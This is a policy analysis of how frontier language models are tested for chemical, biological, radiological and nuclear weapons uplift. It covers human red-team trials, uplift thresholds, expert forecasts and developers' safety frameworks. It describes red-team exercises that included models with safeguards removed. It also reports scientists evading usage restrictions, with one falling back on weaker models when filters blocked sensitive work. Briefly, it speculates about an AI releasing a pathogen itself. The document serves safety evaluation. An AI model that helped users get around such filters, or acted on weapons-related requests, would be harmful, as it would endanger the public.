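In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta and colleagues at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights tested a model that Amazon had not yet released. They invited more than 7,000 people, of whom over 2,000 registered, and ended up with 527 usable "red teams", each one person playing an attacker.

The participants were all non-experts. For three of the weapon types, they had to have taken at least one college-level course in a relevant subject but not finished a degree in it. The researchers excluded complete beginners from these three groups because they thought beginners could not act on a model's advice, and they excluded experts because experts would not need it. The nuclear participants needed no training.

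Participants worked in one of three groups:

- The control group wrote an attack plan in a six-hour session, using a search engine but no model.
- The treatment group wrote a plan in a six-hour session with the model.
- The crossover group wrote a plan without the model, then revised it with the model in a four-hour session on a second day.

This design separates two kinds of uplift. The researchers measured generative uplift, the model's help in writing a plan from scratch, by comparing the treatment group's plans with all the plans written without the model. They measured revisionist uplift, the model's help in improving an existing plan, by comparing the crossover group's first and second drafts.

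Participants assigned to the same weapon type all received the same scenario. The goal was at least 100 casualties in the chemical scenario, at least 100 serious infections in the biological one, and at least 100 people exposed to dangerous radiation in the radiological one. These minimums count different things, and none is a count of deaths. The nuclear scenario had no casualty goal and instead asked participants to plan how to acquire enough material for one weapon and move it to another country.

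The researchers recruited 67 experts to grade the plans. At least two technical experts and two operational experts, such as terrorism scholars and former intelligence officers, rated each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model. They scored each step and estimated the chance that the whole plan would work. A gain counted as "material uplift" if it was statistically significant, was at least 10% of the rating scale, and appeared in both the generative and revisionist comparisons.

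The table gives the main results. The estimated chances are for plans written or revised with the model. Each is the lower of two averages, one from the technical experts and one from the operational experts.

| Result | Chemical | Biological | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material uplift | No | No | Yes | No |
| Share of model's instruction rated expert-level | 69% | 19% | 68% | 26% |
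| Estimated chance of delivering the weapon (nuclear: the material) | 11% | 7% | 23% | 8% |
| Study's threshold for that chance | 55% | 26% | 7% | 17% |
| Estimated chance of reaching the casualty goal | 11% | 2.6% | 21% | – |
| Study's threshold for that chance | 3% | 4% | 2% | – |

Only the radiological results passed every threshold. The gain was clearest in the technical quality of plans written from scratch, and Gupta and colleagues in one place describe it as only slightly above the threshold. In the chemical scenario, revised plans improved on operational measures and came close to the threshold, but the researchers found no technical uplift. The model gave expert-level instruction in every field, so good instruction alone did not make people's plans materially better.

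Amazon then trained the model on examples aimed at the radiological problem and updated its content filters. When the researchers repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

### High uplift with limited deaths

The result shows that uplift and severity are separate quantities. The study's radiological scenario aimed to expose at least 100 people to dangerous radiation, which made it more dangerous than a typical dirty bomb, but its harm would still have been limited to people near the source. A developer that ranked risks by measured uplift alone would put this scenario first. Radiological uplift also came first in the study's list of follow-up work, with high priority, while a nuclear question had medium priority and everything else had lower priority.

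The rule for material uplift also does not account for severity. When experts estimated a probability, the gain had to reach ten percentage points to count as material, whatever the weapon. If a model raised the chance of starting a pandemic by nine points per attempt, there would be about one extra pandemic for every 11 attempts, but the gain would not count as material unless some other rating rose enough.

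The thresholds for a plan's chance of success have a different problem, which is that they are lowest for the types of attack that have failed most often, regardless of how many people those attacks could kill. It makes sense to compare a model's help with how often such attacks have worked before, and Gupta and colleagues based most of the thresholds on the POICN database of past plots. Of 387 chemical plots in which the plotters apparently meant to release something, 214 led to a release (55%) and 11 caused at least 100 casualties (3%). Only three of 42 radiological plots led to a release, so the threshold for that type was 7%. The radiological plans passed with an estimated 23%, which would have been too low to pass for chemical or biological plans.

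The biological result is the least certain of the four. No biological plot in the database had caused 100 casualties, so the researchers used the four plots that had caused at least ten. Technical experts gave the model-assisted plans a 2.6% chance of reaching the goal, while operational experts gave them 19.6%. The disease in the scenario also doesn't normally spread from person to person, so the study provides almost no evidence about pandemic-class attacks. Its finding that biology showed the least uplift is therefore no reason to worry less about the biological events that could do the most harm.

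### Biology trials with very different results

Other researchers have measured much larger gains in biology. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a trial run by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefense experts graded the plans against a detailed list of steps.

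In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the internet group averaged 25%. People using Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, averaged 63%, or 2.53 times as much, and people using the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, or 1.70 times as much. Anthropic had set its threshold for stricter safeguards at 2.8 times the internet group's average, or 70%. Every participant still made at least one critical error.

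Opus 4 was below the threshold, but the result was uncertain. Anthropic gives a margin of 13 points either way on the 63%, so the ratio could be anywhere from 2.0 to about 3.0. The groups were also small, with eight to ten people in each, according to Gupta and colleagues. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out the need for them. It hasn't repeated the trial on later top models such as Claude Opus 4.6. It applies the stricter safeguards to any model at least as capable as Opus 4, and reserves the expensive trials for weaker models that might not need them.

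Two larger trials appeared in February 2026. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave 57 novices computer-based problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without AI models. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, each did longer coding tasks in only one of these conditions.

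The models helped on seven of the eight sets. For the eighth, participants had already received the key scientific paper, so the models had less to add. Novices who used the models beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The figure that people usually quote from this trial, 4.16, is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a roughly 3.4-fold increase. The models often scored higher alone than with a novice, which suggests that the novices didn't make full use of them.

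Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such gains carry over to physical work. They gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt five tasks modeled on producing a virus. Half had only the internet, and half also had the leading AI models of mid-2025 without safety filters. Of the 77 people with AI, four (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

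The AI group did better on smaller measures. It succeeded in growing cells more often (69% versus 55%, just short of statistical significance) and got further through almost every stage of the work. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

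Too few people completed the core tasks to rule out a substantial effect. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete them. At the rates they saw, they calculated that a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Anthropic had also found no uplift in a 2024 laboratory pilot, but that involved eight people and basic tasks that nearly everyone completed.

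| Trial | What participants did | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude Opus 4) | Wrote a plan over two days | 25% average score | 63% average score |
| Zhang and colleagues | Solved problems on a computer | About 5% accuracy | Over 17% accuracy |
| Hong and colleagues | Worked in a laboratory for eight weeks | 6.6% finished core tasks | 5.2% finished core tasks |

All three trials tested novices on biology, but the measured effect ranges from a large gain to none. The ranking of the first two depends on how the gain is calculated. Zhang and colleagues found a larger gain than Anthropic as a ratio of percentages (3.4 against 2.5), but a smaller one as an odds ratio (4.16 against 5.1). A threshold such as "2.8 times the control group" therefore means little without a specified task and measure, and a developer can't use it to compare biology with chemistry unless both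 tests have the same format.

These results are also going out of date quickly, because all three trials used models from 2025 that stronger ones have since replaced. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that its 2025 models had been well below the level needed to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it could no longer say this of its current models.

### What Anthropic has seen users do

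Trials show what people can do when researchers ask them to try, but developers can also look at what users attempt on their own. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five biological cases. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no company had published such evidence before.

All five cases involved working scientists who got around Anthropic's restrictions on where people can use its models. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them intended harm. Two cases involved research that could make a virus more dangerous. In a third, a user drafted a grant application about how certain viruses evade the immune system. The last two were toxin projects with mostly medical aims. Anthropic also checked 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research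 efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

The trials provide little evidence about people like these, who already have the skills that novices lack. In one of the virus cases, Anthropic's filters kept the researcher from using its stronger models for the sensitive work. The researcher used weaker models instead, and Anthropic judged that these gave mainly clerical help. The toxin projects went ahead largely unblocked. Anthropic had designed the filters to keep novices from making known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects, but the people working on these projects were experts studying new compounds.

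All five cases are biological by weapon type, although toxins also count as chemical. Their potential scale of harm differs, however. One of the virus projects concerned a disease that could cause a pandemic if it began to spread easily between people, while the toxins could harm only the people exposed to them. A filter could reasonably treat those two projects very differently.

The cases are weak evidence about which weapon types attract the most misuse. Anthropic chose them because they were notable, and its report has sections on biological misuse and conventional weapons but none on chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The missing sections could mean Anthropic found nothing in those areas, searched them less thoroughly, or preferred not to publish its findings.

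### Why testing follows weapon type

Developers say they want to prevent severe harm, but they mostly test one scientific field at a time, for good practical reasons.

Expertise is the most obvious reason to organize the tests by weapon type. Gupta and colleagues needed separate technical graders for chemistry and biology, though largely the same people could grade the radiological and nuclear plans. Researchers who advise on policy face the same limits. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NIST AI 6001 RFC*, submitted to the US standards agency NIST in June 2024, covers only biological risks, its authors' area of expertise, and not chemical, radiological or nuclear risks. Operational knowledge is less tied to weapon type. Amazon's 32 operational experts generally worked on several types, because questions such as whether the police would notice a plot come up for all of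 them.

The tasks also differ by weapon type. A small group's main obstacle to a nuclear weapon is getting the material, so Amazon's nuclear scenario tested that and left out building or using a weapon. The other three scenarios covered making and using the weapon. A single test for "mass-casualty weapons" would have to combine these tasks, and its average score would not show which task the model had helped with.

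Evaluators can also reuse question sets, which scientists write by subject. One is *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents carry out biological tasks on a computer. Major AI companies already use it before releasing models. On another, the Virology Capabilities Test, human experts average about 22% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48%, according to Anthropic. Developers can use such sets to track progress from one model to the next, though nobody knows what a score of 48% implies for public safety.

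Governments hold some of the knowledge that a realistic test needs. Anthropic says that governments know more than companies about the plans and intentions of potential attackers, and it has had American and British government institutes test its models before release. Koessler and colleagues describe a split between government departments, which is another reason to keep the tests separate.

The most basic reason for organizing uplift tests by weapon type is that researchers can't test the final harm. They can check whether a plan is technically correct, but they can't let anyone carry it out. Anthropic adds that the test tasks must also be substitutes for the dangerous ones, that experts disagree about how much hands-on skill matters, and that nobody knows how skilled a real attacker would be. Evaluators therefore measure the steps that come before the harm, and those steps belong to particular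 sciences.

Finally, developers can see what to fix when results are reported by weapon type. Amazon knew its model had a radiological problem, so it could write training examples for it. If its researchers had reported only that the model helped with attacks on 100 or more people, its engineers would have had to work out which kind of attack.

These reasons support running tests by weapon type, but not applying the same threshold to every type.

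### Proposals to test for scale

Some biosecurity researchers want evaluators to choose what to test by the scale of harm. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for this in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*. They argue that asking whether a model helps with "bioweapons planning" is too vague, because it covers small attacks as well as catastrophic ones, and that it misses accidents, since a well-meaning scientist could use a model to create something that escapes from a laboratory.

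Some researchers propose that evaluators start with AI abilities that could make it easier to cause a pandemic in people, or a similar disaster among animals or plants. To identify these abilities, they draw on decades of policy on risky biological research, which already singles out work such as making a disease spread more easily. They advise against building tests around lists of known disease agents, because a list can't cover agents that nobody has made yet and may give false reassurance.

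Part of their argument is that testing for every possible biological accident or crime would be an impossibly large job, and that restrictions based on such broad tests would hold back medical research. Starting with the worst outcomes keeps both the testing and the restrictions narrow. This focus fits the history of epidemics, in which a few very large ones caused almost all the deaths.

The proposal has a measurement problem, which Pannu and colleagues partly acknowledge. They say it is hard to define in numbers how much a model must speed up dangerous work before it counts. Many of the abilities they list are also useful for designing vaccines, so a high score would show that a model is powerful without showing that it is likely to cause harm. An evaluator who tested only for pandemic potential would also miss help with an attack like the 2001 anthrax letters, whose main effect was disruption.

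Other researchers also sort risks by scale of harm. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) calls for governments to require tests for pandemic-level risks before developers release advanced biological models. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) told the US AI Safety Institute that many chemical and biological AI models could not enable pandemic-scale harm and that some would need no safety measures. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes sorting data about disease agents before anyone trains a model on it, using five levels that rise with the data's expected contribution to pandemic risk.

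All of these proposals still start with a weapon type or a scientific field. They divide biology by scale, but they include no method for deciding whether a given score in biology is worse than one in nuclear physics. Dividing biology by scale may be enough, since its possible outcomes vary more than those of any other type.

The Johns Hopkins comments to NIST combine the two groupings more explicitly. NIST's draft guidance had a single category called "CBRN Information". The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security thought this category was too broad, because it covered ordinary facts about natural diseases and "dangerous biological materials" that might harm only one person. The Center also thought it was too narrow, because a model that ran a robotic laboratory could be dangerous without giving anyone information.

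The center asked NIST to refer to "capabilities" instead, and to define them as those that could enable harm to society as a whole by chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear means. It also wanted NIST to separate the four types, because the measures that reduce each risk are different. NIST would then use the scale of harm to decide which capabilities matter, and the weapon type to decide what to do about them. The scheme would work better if it defined "societal-level" harm with a number, since the term is as open to interpretation as "mass destruction" was.

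### Whether chemistry gets too little testing

Starting with the largest possible harms has mostly meant starting with biology. Gupta and colleagues list 11 studies from 2023 to 2026 with human participants, including their own. Nine dealt only or mainly with biology, two covered several weapon types, and none focused on chemistry.

Anthropic explains its priorities by scale of harm. It puts biological threats with pandemic potential first because one successful attack could do enormous damage. It expects that an attacker would need many separate chemical attacks to cause catastrophic harm, which would give the authorities chances to intervene. It still considers chemical weapons a priority and says it will continue to examine them.

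This reasoning is sound for the very largest events, but it could leave a gap for smaller ones. Most recorded CBRN attacks are chemical, and the chemical plots in Amazon's sample led to a release about twice as often as the biological ones. The attack on Halabja shows how deadly chemical weapons can be, although a government carried it out. In Amazon's test, chemistry had the highest share of expert-level instruction and came close to the uplift threshold on operational measures. None of this shows that current models provide material uplift towards chemical weapons, but the evidence that they don't is limited.

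The gap is more serious when the harm floor is lower. A developer that cares only about events on the scale of COVID-19 can reasonably spend little on chemical tests. But if its floor is 100 or 1,000 deaths, as in several existing definitions, a chemical attack could exceed it, and the developer needs a chemical test as good as its biological one. A developer that looks only at the top severity band will neglect the mass-casualty band below it, though grouping by severity doesn't have to favor biology.

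### From a test score to a risk estimate

Developers could keep testing by weapon type and then convert the results into expected harm. GovAI, a research institute, has published work on using capability evaluations to estimate bioterrorism risk. Citing this work, Anthropic says preliminary analysis suggests that AI could materially increase the likelihood of chemical or biological attacks, but that the methods still leave a great deal of uncertainty.

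In its simplest form, such a conversion is the earlier calculation of expected deaths, with the probability of an attack split into two parts:

added deaths per year = attempts per year × added chance of success × deaths per success

An uplift test informs only the added chance of success, and only indirectly.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to derive a capability threshold from a risk limit, as Koessler and colleagues propose. As an invented example, suppose a developer decides that its model may add at most one expected death a year, and assumes one attempt a year for each kind of attack. If a successful attack would kill ten people, the model may raise the chance of success by up to ten percentage points. If it would kill a million, the limit is 0.0001 percentage points, which is 100,000 times lower.

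The example also shows that human trials can miss small effects. By the standard sample-size formula, researchers would need about 8,000 people in each group to reliably detect a rise in success from 5% to 6%. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had about 77 in each group. A trial of that size might detect a ten-point rise in some circumstances, but no feasible trial could detect a rise of one in a million.

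A developer could therefore use measured uplift to set triggers for attacks with limited death tolls. For pandemic-class attacks, any increase in risk large enough to detect in a trial would already be far more than most people would accept. The trigger for those attacks has to be an ability of the model, as Pannu and colleagues propose, and the developer has to act before anyone can show that the ability makes an attack more likely to succeed.

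## What expert forecasts add

A risk threshold requires a probability for an event of a stated size. Attack records, consequence models and uplift tests don't provide one for events that have never happened, so some researchers define an event, such as an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and ask experts how likely it is. The answers are opinions, but the experts can consider attackers, AI models and public health together, while no single test covers all three.

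The Delphi method is one way to make expert opinions more rigorous, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies it to AI. Experts make estimates alone, discuss them as a group and then revise them. Because many specialists have little practice with probabilities, they also do short calibration exercises, and people with good forecasting records question their reasoning.

### The chance of an AI-enabled epidemic

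The largest study of this kind comes from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which researches how well people predict major risks. In 2025 it published forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. They estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They estimated it again under various assumptions about what AI could do.

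The table gives the experts' median answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The last column multiplies each probability by 100,000 deaths, so it is a minimum.

| Assumption | Median probability for 2028 | Minimum expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 300 |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% | 1,500 |
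| AI lets half of non-experts complete a demanding virology procedure | 1.25% | 1,250 |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders | 0.4% | 400 |

The generalists gave similar answers. The experts thought the safeguards would remove about 90% of the added risk, although one of the two depends on governments rather than AI developers.

Expected deaths would be higher than the table shows, because some epidemics would kill far more than 100,000 people. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that AI could raise the annual probability of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Those figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, 14 times FRI's minimum.

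One of the assumptions soon came true. Most participants did not expect AI to match the top virologists until after 2030, but FRI and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. If the forecasts were consistent, later estimates for 2028 should have moved towards 1.5%.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a later FRI survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the definition now included outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The two panels may have held different views, or forecasters may find a test score more alarming as a hypothetical than after a model has achieved it.

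The later survey better shows how forecasters connect an uplift test to real harm. They first predicted the results of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. The median forecaster expected 27% of novices with AI to finish the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

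Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters about hypothetical repeats of the trial with newer models. If 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, the median forecast of outbreak risk was 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it was 1.3%. So the forecasters thought a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would roughly double the risk of an outbreak. These forecasts convert test scores into risk, but the conversion rests entirely on judgement.

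### Nuclear war and engineered pathogens at the same scale

Forecasters can also compare weapon types at a fixed level of harm. FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did this in 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, who made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in population to below 5,000. For comparison, COVID-19 killed about 0.2% of humanity in its first two years.

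The table shows median probabilities by 2100. The pathogen figures come from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, and the nuclear figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*.

| Cause | Level of harm | Superforecasters | Experts in that field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogens | Catastrophe | 0.8% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | Catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
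| Engineered pathogens | Extinction | 0.01% | 1% |
| Nuclear weapons | Extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% |

Superforecasters and experts both thought a nuclear catastrophe more likely than one from an engineered pathogen. For extinction, the superforecasters again ranked nuclear risk higher, but the experts ranked engineered pathogens higher. The experts' extinction ranking is weak evidence, because it compares estimates from seven biorisk experts with estimates from 13 nuclear experts, and each set of experts may have been more worried about its own subject. When Williams treats all the tournament's experts as one group, biological risk ranks below nuclear risk for both catastrophe and extinction.

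The order also changes at the lower end of the scale. Superforecasters expected two biological attacks with at least 1,000 deaths by 2050, or about one every 14 years. They gave a 4% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2030, or about 0.5% a year. So they expected biological attacks more than ten times as often as nuclear ones at a floor of 1,000 deaths, but thought nuclear weapons five times as likely to be the cause at a floor of 10% of humanity. These ratios are rough because the questions differ in their deadlines and wording, but those differences can't easily explain such a large reversal. A developer can't say which weapon type is the bigger risk without choosing a harm floor.

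The floor also determined which weapons FRI asked about. FRI left out dirty bombs because its experts didn't think these weapons could plausibly cause a catastrophe. A list based on the CBRN label would have included them automatically.

Forecasters explained their estimates, and their reasons differed by weapon type. The nuclear teams disagreed mainly about nuclear winter, a theorized effect in which smoke from burning cities cools the climate and ruins harvests. Some thought a regional war could cause it, while others doubted that even a global war would. Forecasters considering engineered pathogens disagreed about how hard it would be to make one that was both deadly and contagious enough, and why anyone would want a weapon that can't be aimed. So even comparing risks by severity requires specialists in each weapon type to explain the estimates.

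### Tiny probabilities and no feedback

The extinction figures are the least reliable, partly because people handle very small probabilities badly. Morris (2023) writes in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* that people usually treat a tiny chance as zero but overestimate it when made to think about it. If forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, their answers could be wrong by a factor of 1,000.

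Wording can matter even more. In a survey of the public alongside the tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages and one in 15 million when they answered in odds. The two versions of the survey also gave different examples of probabilities. In the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an FRI employee suggests the effect was probably smaller for experts and superforecasters, who are more used to the subject or to probabilities. That is plausible, but the effect on the public was so large that even a much weaker effect would matter.

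Individual forecasts also vary widely around the medians. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* converts the nuclear forecasts into annual probabilities. Even without the ten of 161 forecasters who answered zero, the 95th percentile is almost 6,000 times the 5th. Forecasts vary less for an epidemic with 100,000 deaths, which is a less remote event than extinction. Still, the middle half of the answers in the survey by Parry and colleagues ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The range narrowed in the second round, but by then forecasters had seen one another's answers, so they may have been conforming rather than becoming more accurate.

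Some of the experts' answers are hard to reconcile. The biorisk experts' median forecast for biological attacks with more than 100,000 deaths by 2050 was zero, yet they gave a 3% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. Williams suggests that they may not have connected the two questions, or may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen itself. They may also have expected most of the danger after 2050.

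Forecasters ordinarily improve by finding out when they were wrong, but that is almost impossible with events this rare. If the true risk of a large human-caused epidemic were 0.3% a year, the chance of seeing none in ten years would be 97%. If it were 1.5%, the chance would still be 86%. Ten years without one would be very little help in judging which estimate was right.

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to get around this by scoring short-term questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the 38 tournament questions with known answers. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a formula that extended existing trends. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risk, so these results can't show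 whether the worried or the unworried forecasters are right.

Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%, but it did reach that level. Forecasters also expected the virology result to come years later than it did. But they overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory trial. They seem to have underestimated what models can do in tests and overestimated how much this helps beginners in practice, so there is no simple way to correct their estimates of risk.

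### Setting a threshold or ranking priorities

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, consider whether estimates like these could serve as thresholds. They think developers should estimate catastrophic risks even though it is difficult, but warn that for rare or novel catastrophes the result may be a very broad range rather than a clear line.

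Whether the world is within a limit on expected deaths can depend on which forecasters a regulator asks. Suppose the limit were 100 expected deaths a year from human-caused epidemics, and each qualifying outbreak killed 100,000 people. The median forecast of 0.3% implies 300 expected deaths a year, three times the limit. But a quarter of the forecasters gave probabilities that imply five or fewer, and another quarter gave probabilities that imply at least 1,000.

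For CBRN weapons, Raman and colleagues favor capability thresholds based on uplift studies, if researchers can design good ones. A model would cross the threshold if it were "substantially more useful" than sources such as the internet and technical manuals for malicious use of a CBRN weapon. They also want a margin of safety. For instance, a developer could compare the threshold with the upper end of the uplift estimate instead of the average, so that greater uncertainty would count against releasing the model.

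Forecasts are better suited to ranking risks than to estimating their exact probabilities. FRI found that people who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for the others, which suggests that much of the disagreement comes from general optimism or pessimism. That affects the absolute numbers more than each person's ranking. A developer could reasonably use forecasts to decide which tests to run first, or to identify which results would worry experts most.

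Ranking doesn't determine how much uplift is "substantial". Raman and colleagues define it as more than merely detectable, to avoid punishing developers whose tests can detect small effects. That threshold is too lenient for pandemic-class attacks, since even an undetectable increase could be unacceptable.

Elsewhere, they recommend grading harms by size, with bands such as 0 to 10 deaths and 11 to 100. Their CBRN threshold doesn't use these bands, so the same wording covers a dirty bomb and a pandemic. They hope developers will eventually add explicit risk tolerances and likelihoods to such thresholds. A developer could use the bands sooner, by triggering safeguards at lower levels of uplift when the possible death toll is higher. This wouldn't require first agreeing on the probability of an attack.

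## What developers' safety frameworks say

Few developers grade harm into numbered bands like those Raman and colleagues recommend. A typical framework names a group of weapon types, describes the harm with a word such as "severe" or "catastrophic", and triggers safeguards when a model gives someone enough help. The wording has changed a lot since 2023, and the largest developers no longer agree on which weapon types to cover.

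### From a shared list to OpenAI's five criteria

The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report describes CBRN as a domain on which developers agree because the harm could be so severe. But the four weapon types did not each have to pass a severity test.

OpenAI has since applied something closer to such a test. Its first framework, from 2023, tracked CBRN as one category. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) fully tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

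1. Plausible: there is an identifiable route from the model to severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests can closely follow the ability that would cause the harm.
3. Severe: the harm could reach a stated size.
4. Net new: nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly undo it.

Apart from measurability, these features closely resemble the ones that the Forum thinks make a risk suitable for a framework. Measurability matters because a risk that could kill millions may not be fully tracked if nobody knows how to test for it.

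OpenAI counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The company set this threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. It deals with smaller harms through other policies.

Biological and chemical weapons met the criteria, and OpenAI tracks them together. Nuclear and radiological weapons became a "research category", a label for risks that OpenAI wants to understand or measure better before it sets thresholds. OpenAI also moved the risk of AI persuasion out of the framework, according to the accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

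Putting nuclear and radiological weapons in one research category hides that they probably fall short on different criteria. A nuclear explosion would easily be severe enough, but much of the relevant knowledge is secret, so a company can't readily test for it. Dirty bombs are closer to failing on severity, because most published estimates involve few deaths and tens of billions of dollars in damage, which is below OpenAI's threshold.

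### What triggers OpenAI's safeguards

OpenAI has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches "High" if, compared with the tools of 2021, it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards in place before releasing the model. A model reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of creating a biological threat without human involvement. OpenAI would then stop developing the model until it had worked out adequate safeguards.

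OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" thresholds do not specify a number of deaths, though OpenAI associates "Critical" with an outbreak that could kill millions and "High" with more frequent attacks by non-state groups. As written, "High" could therefore cover help with an attack that causes far fewer than the thousands of deaths that justify tracking the category.

Severity also affects testing. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because biological threats could do more harm than chemical ones, and it uses the results as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category. This works only if a model's biological ability is a good guide to its chemical ability. In Amazon's study of all four weapon types, graders rated far more of the model's chemical instruction as expert-level than of its biological instruction. The study covered only one model and one set of tasks, but it suggests that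 a biological test could miss a chemical problem.

### Why OpenAI has a second framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats CBRN as a single category again. OpenAI wrote it to meet legal requirements, and it serves as both the framework that California's frontier AI law requires and a public summary of the company's safety practices under the European Union's code of practice for AI models. The Preparedness Framework remains OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks, and the company says its definition of catastrophic risk may differ from the legal ones.

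The regulatory document covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. If the Preparedness Framework's "thousands" means at least 2,000 and its "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, its thresholds are at least 40 times higher for deaths and 200 times higher for financial harm.

However, the triggers are almost the same. The regulatory document sorts models into three CBRN tiers, and the wording of the upper two closely follows the "High" and "Critical" thresholds. Tier 2 mentions only biological and chemical threats, and the examples in tier 3 are biological. Despite the CBRN heading, a model that helped a novice with a dirty bomb or a nuclear weapon would not meet the tier 2 definition as written.

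OpenAI says that building a nuclear weapon takes classified expertise, scarce material and specialized equipment, and that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It promises more research on both nuclear and radiological threats. Its reasoning applies well to nuclear weapons but largely doesn't apply to dirty bombs, which don't need a nuclear explosion or the material for one.

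The two documents can coexist because the CBRN label determines what OpenAI must discuss with regulators, while the tiers determine what it does about a model. Lowering the harm floor from thousands of deaths to 50 changed which risks the document covers but barely changed the level of help that triggers safeguards.

### Anthropic's move to chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic used CBRN thresholds for longer. According to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), it added one in March 2025 for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last edition before version 3.0, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) replaced the CBRN thresholds with thresholds for "chemical/biological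 weapons".

Anthropic explained its narrower focus in a footnote to the risk report it published that month, saying that knowledge can greatly speed up work on chemical and biological weapons, whereas access to materials is the main constraint on radiological and nuclear ones. It described the narrower focus as temporary and said it was still working with the US Department of Energy on nuclear risks.

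The evidence supports this reasoning better for nuclear weapons than for radiological ones, where Amazon's study found its clearest uplift. That result counts against assuming that knowledge makes little difference, though it doesn't show that radioactive material is easy to get, because participants wrote plans without having to obtain anything. The limited death toll of most radiological attacks would be a stronger reason for leaving radiological weapons out.

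Anthropic kept chemical weapons on the list even though it thinks chemical attacks are less likely to reach a catastrophic scale. If it had sorted by maximum harm alone, it might have kept nuclear weapons and dropped chemical ones.

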